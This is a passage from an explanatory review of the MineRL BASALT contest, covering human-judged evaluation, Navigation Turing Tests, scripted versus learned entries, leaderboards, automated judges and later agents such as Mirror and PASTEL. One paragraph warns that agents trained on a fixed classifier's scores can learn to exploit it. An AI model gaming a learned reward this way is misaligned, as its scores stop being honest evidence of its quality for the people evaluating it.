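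Finding out who disagrees with whom would be harder, because the organisers collected no demographic data. Milani and colleagues explain that omitting these data makes participants harder to identify, but they acknowledge that they missed an opportunity to study how background affects the assessments. All the task descriptions were in English, which narrows the range of judges further. The BASALT data therefore cannot show whether different groups of people would accept the same thing, which matters for the 2021 proposal's idea of holding AI systems to what a "reasonable person" would accept.

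### Telling people from agents

Every BASALT form asked which player seemed more human-like. Milani also studied that judgment separately, with colleagues at Microsoft Research and elsewhere, in the Human Navigation Turing Test. In this test, which Sam Devlin and colleagues introduced in 2021, judges watch a person and an agent move through a video game and say which looks more human. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of assessments of an agent that judges could not reliably distinguish from a person. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) compared such an agent with two earlier ones.

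The player starts on an island in a 3D combat game, jumps to the main map and goes to one of 16 possible goals. Both earlier agents had learned from a reward for getting there quickly. The "symbolic" agent received a compact numerical description of its surroundings, and the "hybrid" agent also received the picture. The researchers watched both agents and saw sudden turns, collisions with walls and occasional slow movement. They built a third agent from the hybrid by adding a penalty for each fault and giving it finer control over its turns. All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds of play, so any difference in how human they looked was not due to speed.

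The researchers recruited 50 judges for each of the earlier agents and 92 for the new one, again through Mechanical Turk. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, chose the one in each pair that moved "more like a human would in the real world", and said why and how certain they were. Judges could not call a draw. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing.

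| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83–1.00 |
| New agent | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |

Judges' experience with games did not predict their accuracy for any of the agents. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everyone has seen people walk and run, and they expect experience to matter in a full game. The result gives little reason to drop the Minecraft quiz, since judging a village house requires knowledge of the game. Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were equally accurate when judging the symbolic and hybrid agents but more certain about the hybrid, possibly because its videos were almost twice as long.

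To explain their choices, judges most often mentioned how smoothly the player moved, whether it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. The more accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, while the less accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Both groups relied on the same features but had different beliefs about what AI can do, so their accuracy could change as agents improve.

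The judges may not have been answering the same question. The researchers checked 53 of the explanations to see whether judges were thinking of a person in the real world or someone playing a video game. The question referred to the real world, but only two explanations clearly did, while 11 referred to games and 40 were unclear. One judge argued that a real person would be hurt by such a jump, and another recognised the way players bump into walls when distracted. BASALT's wording is clearer because it contrasts "human-like" with "a bot or computer player".

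The new agent passed, but this does not prove that it moves like a person. With six trials per judge, the median is a coarse measure. If every answer were independent and judges recognised the person 55% of the time, the median judge would still get three out of six right, and the agent would usually pass. The average over all 552 answers would probably show the difference. Passing is also easier in a small study, because fewer judges produce a wider interval. A test of equivalence would have to set a limit in advance, such as 55% accuracy, and require the whole interval to lie below it. All 92 judges saw the same six pairs of videos, so adding judges would make the result more precise for those videos but would not show how the agent behaves elsewhere.

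The agent convinced human judges after training on a hand-written reward that included penalties for turning too sharply, hitting walls and moving too slowly. An agent judged without a reward function can therefore still be trained with one. In this case people could name the faults, and the game could measure each of them. Milani and colleagues doubt that a hand-written reward would work for a task like BASALT's village house.

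## What the rankings showed and how later agents are compared

None of the winning teams described in the two competition reports wrote a reward function, which supports the organisers' claim that reward functions for their tasks are hard to write. But the winners in both years relied heavily on scripts, so the rankings are weaker evidence about learning from human feedback than the organisers had hoped.

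### Scripts and imitation in 2021

KAIROS, the 2021 winner, divided each task into subtasks and wrote a program to switch between them. The agent explored with a policy learned from the organisers' demonstrations, and its image classifier recognised caves, animals and open ground. The team hard-coded most of the rest, including how to build the pen and the house. Another module estimated the agent's position from its actions, at 0.216 metres per frame of walking, to help it return to animals it had passed. The estimate drifted when the agent got stuck behind an obstacle, because the module kept counting steps.

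Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) later tested which parts of their agent mattered in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, using 268 comparisons from seven people. The TrueSkill ratings for overall performance were 32.6 for human players, 25.5 for the full agent, 24.2 for a version that moved at random instead of using the learned navigation, and 20.3 for a pure behavioural-cloning agent. The deviations were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the 1.3-point gain from learned navigation could easily be chance. Most of the full agent's lead over behavioural cloning came from the scripts and the classifier that triggered them.

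On MakeWaterfall, the full agent received a higher rating than the human players, 26.5 to 24.4. The human recordings came from the demonstration data, which included failed attempts, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The agent's largest lead was for speed, which Goecks and colleagues attribute to people taking longer to look for a good spot.

The other two prize-winners relied more on learning. Obsidian, which placed second, used IQ-Learn, an imitation method that infers from demonstrations both how to act and what reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. The team applied it to all four tasks with few changes and gave the agent a memory of earlier frames, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the attempt instead of wandering off.

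NotYourRL, in third place, trained its agent by imitation and also built a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a judge would prefer. Because the team ran short of time, it generated the preferences automatically, always ranking human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left the reward model out of its final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. For example, a network can learn to tell human play from an agent's without learning what makes a good animal pen.

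None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. The contest rewarded learning from people, but the winning agents learned from demonstrations and, in KAIROS's case, labelled images, rather than from people's judgments of the agents' behaviour.

### The 2022 leaderboard

For the second contest, the organisers asked teams to fine-tune VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft model, with human feedback. The table gives the normalised scores of the teams that won main or research prizes and of the organisers' reference players.

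| Entry | Main method | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Detectors and scripts | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from similar demonstrations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Modified behavioural cloning | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
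| Baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus human preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Reward model from preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

In their text, Milani and colleagues give GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but the four scores in their table add up to 2.91. The order is the same either way, since UniTeam's scores add up to only 0.52.

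GoUp noticed that all four tasks follow one sequence: walk around, find a target, then do something there. A fine-tuned VPT model controlled the walking, and image detectors found the targets. To train the detectors, the team labelled about 10,000 pictures of caves and holes, 10,000 of flat and uneven ground, 4,000 of animals and 1,750 for mountain tops. Scripts carried out the final step. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, and corrected its orientation by detecting straight lines in the image.

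UniTeam's agent used VPT to turn its recent frames into a list of numbers, searched the demonstrations for the moment with the closest numbers, and copied what the human player did next. It searched again when the two situations diverged, or after 128 steps. The team voggite kept behavioural cloning but gave more weight to rare, important actions such as pouring water. It also hand-coded some consequences of those actions, so an agent that had just poured water became more likely to climb down to take its picture.

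The organisers' baseline struggled with tasks that had several stages. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes this to the short span of frames the model considers, which makes long-term planning difficult. VPT's memory holds 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play.

KAIROS and KABasalt came closest to what the organisers had asked for. KAIROS showed people pairs of videos of its agent during training, fitted a reward model to their choices, and trained the agent both to imitate the demonstrations and to earn the learned reward. KABasalt planned something similar but had to make VPT work with reinforcement-learning software that was not built for it, and was still developing its system when the report appeared. Both teams finished below the baseline, by 0.04 and 0.06. Preferences brought no detectable gain, but the gaps are too small to conclude that they made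 the agents worse. The contest also made preference learning difficult, because teams had one older graphics card and tight limits on training time and feedback.

### Intent and metric

Milani and colleagues call aligning a contest's metric with its intent one of the biggest questions for organisers. They write that in reinforcement and imitation learning, entrants can usually place high without meaningfully following the intent. The judges reasonably preferred GoUp's houses and waterfalls, but they were assessing Minecraft play, and the organisers wanted to learn which methods let people teach an agent.

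KAIROS did worse when it followed the competition's intent more closely. The team won in 2021 with a partly scripted agent, then turned to preference learning in 2022 and came ninth of the eleven teams on the published leaderboard.

The organisers responded by keeping the rules open and paying separately for research. Five advisers each read descriptions of the methods, watched the agents and gave $1,000 to one team. UniTeam and KABasalt received two awards each and KAIROS one. The advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious ideas, even when the scores were low. But first prize on the leaderboard was $7,000, so a team that cared about money still had good reason to write scripts.

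A restriction on methods like MineRL Diamond's would have excluded GoUp's building routines. It is less clear whether it would have excluded other entries. The team voggite trained its agent on demonstrations but hand-coded the triggers, and KAIROS trained its 2021 classifier on tens of thousands of human labels but used it only to trigger scripts.

Adding tasks would probably help more than tightening the rules. Shah and colleagues had hoped that counting all four tasks would encourage general methods, but GoUp could still write scripts for four. A scripted approach would need new scripts for every added task, while a general learning method would need only new demonstrations. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues acknowledge that publishing all the data and code may lead researchers to overfit to these tasks and give a false signal of progress. They call for more tasks that a program cannot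 score, in Minecraft and elsewhere.

### Adding an agent to the leaderboard

*BEDD* supplies recordings of 17 players: agents from 13 teams, the baseline, the random agent and two human experts, who are authors of the paper. A researcher with a new agent records it in the test worlds and loads the videos into the organisers' web platform. Judges then compare the new videos with the old ones. TrueSkill can combine their answers with the 3,049 published ones, so nobody has to pay for the old comparisons again.

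Milani and colleagues set five rules because some earlier claims to have solved MineRL's diamond task relied on full access to the game's state, a simplified set of actions or an altered game.

1. The agent may use only the picture on the screen.
2. Researchers may not modify the environments.
3. They may simplify the available actions if they do the same for every method they compare.
4. They must evaluate agents with TrueSkill on the held-out test seeds.
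5. People must do the final evaluation.

These rules make comparisons fairer but still allow scripts. The test seeds are also public, so only good faith prevents a team from tuning its agent to the eleven worlds used for each task.

Judges' answers to the detailed questions can show where an agent fails, as they did for the location and picture of GoUp's waterfalls. On FindCave, judges thought GoUp's agent searched reasonably well and reached promising areas, yet it often failed to find a cave. Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was at fault, although caves and holes were among the targets with the most labelled images. No agent beat the human players on any question. This analysis uses only the 394 comparisons among six players, about 33 per player on each task, so smaller differences between the agents are uncertain.

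### Automated judges

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues propose using automated judges to supplement human ones, and they cite *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* by Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) as a precedent. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier to distinguish human players from agents moving through a video game. The classifiers learned only from labels showing whether each player was actually a human or an agent. The researchers then checked the classifiers against the opinions of 60 human judges.

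The best two classifiers reached 85% accuracy on new recordings. Both used only the player's position over time, while the judges watched video. All six classifiers did poorly at identifying which of two agents looked more human-like, and some ranked the recordings in roughly the opposite order to the judges.

This resembles NotYourRL's problem. A developer needs to know which of two agents is better, and training on "human" and "agent" labels provides no information about that. *BEDD* does provide it, because it includes judges' comparisons between agents, but it has fewer than 1,000 answers per task.

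The human judgments used as the standard varied between the two studies by Devlin and colleagues. In one, an average of 78% of judges found the hybrid agent more human-like than the symbolic one, compared with 62% in the other. The researchers had matched the videos across the studies, and they suggest that the other videos a judge sees may influence the answer.

Devlin and colleagues recommend against using such classifiers as rewards, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. The same objection applies to the hope in *BEDD* that models of human preferences will also serve as reward functions. If an agent is trained on an automated judge's scores, those scores are no longer independent evidence of the agent's quality.

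UniTeam's members soon replaced human judges with a program for one task, FindCave. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) trained a cave classifier with 97.9% accuracy on its validation images and counted an attempt as successful if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. Their search method succeeded in 40% of attempts, against 15–30% for three sizes of fine-tuned VPT. They checked odd cases by hand, such as agents that dug their own cave or walked into a very dark area. They also removed the agent's ability to end the attempt, so the test no longer measured whether it could recognize that it had found a cave, which BASALT's judges had to consider. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which covers a later version of the method, relies on the contest's TrueSkill ranking for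 human evidence.

### Do any agents now match people?

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent with two parts. A video model takes recent frames and generates a short video of what an expert would do next. A second model then chooses keyboard and mouse actions to carry out what the video shows. The second model starts untrained, so at first the result looks nothing like the plan, but it learns from each attempt what its actions do. As the second model improves, the agent gets further into the task and meets new situations to learn from.

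The video model learned from about 2,900 hours of general Minecraft play and then from BASALT's human demonstrations. Mirror therefore had no reward function, and in its main version it never saw which keys the demonstrators pressed. It needed five hours of practice in the game. Ryu and colleagues report these success rates:

| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded actions | UniTeam | GoUp | People |
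|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror is close to human performance at finding caves but far from it on the other tasks. The agents' percentages are consistent with eleven attempts per task, in which case 82% is nine successes. With so few attempts, the true rate behind that 82% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 98%. According to the abstract, Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered task knowledge, but the table supports this only for FindCave. Mirror without recorded actions tied with GoUp on waterfalls and scored below it on both village tasks. Still, Mirror learned what the tasks were from human recordings, which is much closer to the organisers' aim than GoUp's scripts.

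Success rates also leave out much of what BASALT's judges assessed. GoUp's success rate for building houses was 91%, close to the human rate of 100%, but its house score comes to about 0.65 on the judges' scale, where 0 is the random agent and 1 is a human expert. For waterfalls, the 2022 judges found that GoUp made them at a rate fairly close to the human one, but Ryu and colleagues give it a success rate of only 36%. Different definitions of success may explain this. Ryu and colleagues describe GoUp's agent placing the water and then freezing once underwater, so it could make a waterfall and still fail the task.

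Both Malato's and Ryu's groups used BASALT's demonstrations, but neither followed *BEDD*'s rule that people should make the final comparison. *PLAICraft* (2025), another Minecraft dataset, credits *BEDD* with making evaluation more systematic, but that alone doesn't show that it used *BEDD*. Some newer work avoids tasks that need human judges. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent generates games along with scripted players, and only recordings that pass a program's check become training data. This works for an instruction such as "shoot all the red targets", where a program can count the targets, but it offers no obvious way to produce examples of a beautiful waterfall.

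### Preferences about whole policies

Milani later used pairwise comparisons for a different purpose in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Users compare policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions, instead of videos of single attempts. The policies are decision trees, which a person can read as a series of simple tests. Two trees may earn the same reward even if one is much shorter and easier to check.

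The method, PASTEL, describes each tree by a list of features $f$, including its reward, its depth and its number of leaves. The user's preferences are a list of weights $\theta$ on those features, and the probability of choosing tree 1 over tree 2 is

$$\Pr(\text{tree 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}(f_1-f_2)}}$$

PASTEL keeps several estimates of $\theta$. In each round it discards trees that another tree equals or beats on every feature, since comparing those reveals little about the user's trade-offs. It shows the user the pair whose answer is most uncertain and uses the answer to update its estimates. It then creates new trees by swapping and altering branches of old ones, favouring trees that its estimates predict the user would like.

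The researchers tested PASTEL on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and PotholeWorld, a simple driving task. The chosen trees scored 0.99 after 20 questions on CartPole and 0.98 after 40 on PotholeWorld, where 1 is roughly the best match to the user's weights that the researchers could find. Without new trees, the scores fell to 0.89 and 0.94. Asking all the questions before creating any new trees made no real difference on CartPole but reduced the PotholeWorld score to 0.72, probably because the early trees were too poor for PASTEL to learn much about the user from them.

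The researchers simulated all of these preferences by generating 35 sets of weights for each environment and drawing the answers from the formula above. PASTEL assumes the same formula, so the experiments show that it can recover preferences of this form, but they don't show that people's preferences have this form. The test of robustness to noise is also hard to interpret, because the paper labels $\beta = 10$ the easy setting and $\beta = 50$ the hard one, but in the printed formula a larger $\beta$ makes the user more consistent.

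Milani and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may change over time and may not be linear. They say they left people out partly for ethical reasons, because user studies can burden participants without clearly helping the research. They recommend studies with real users as a next step.
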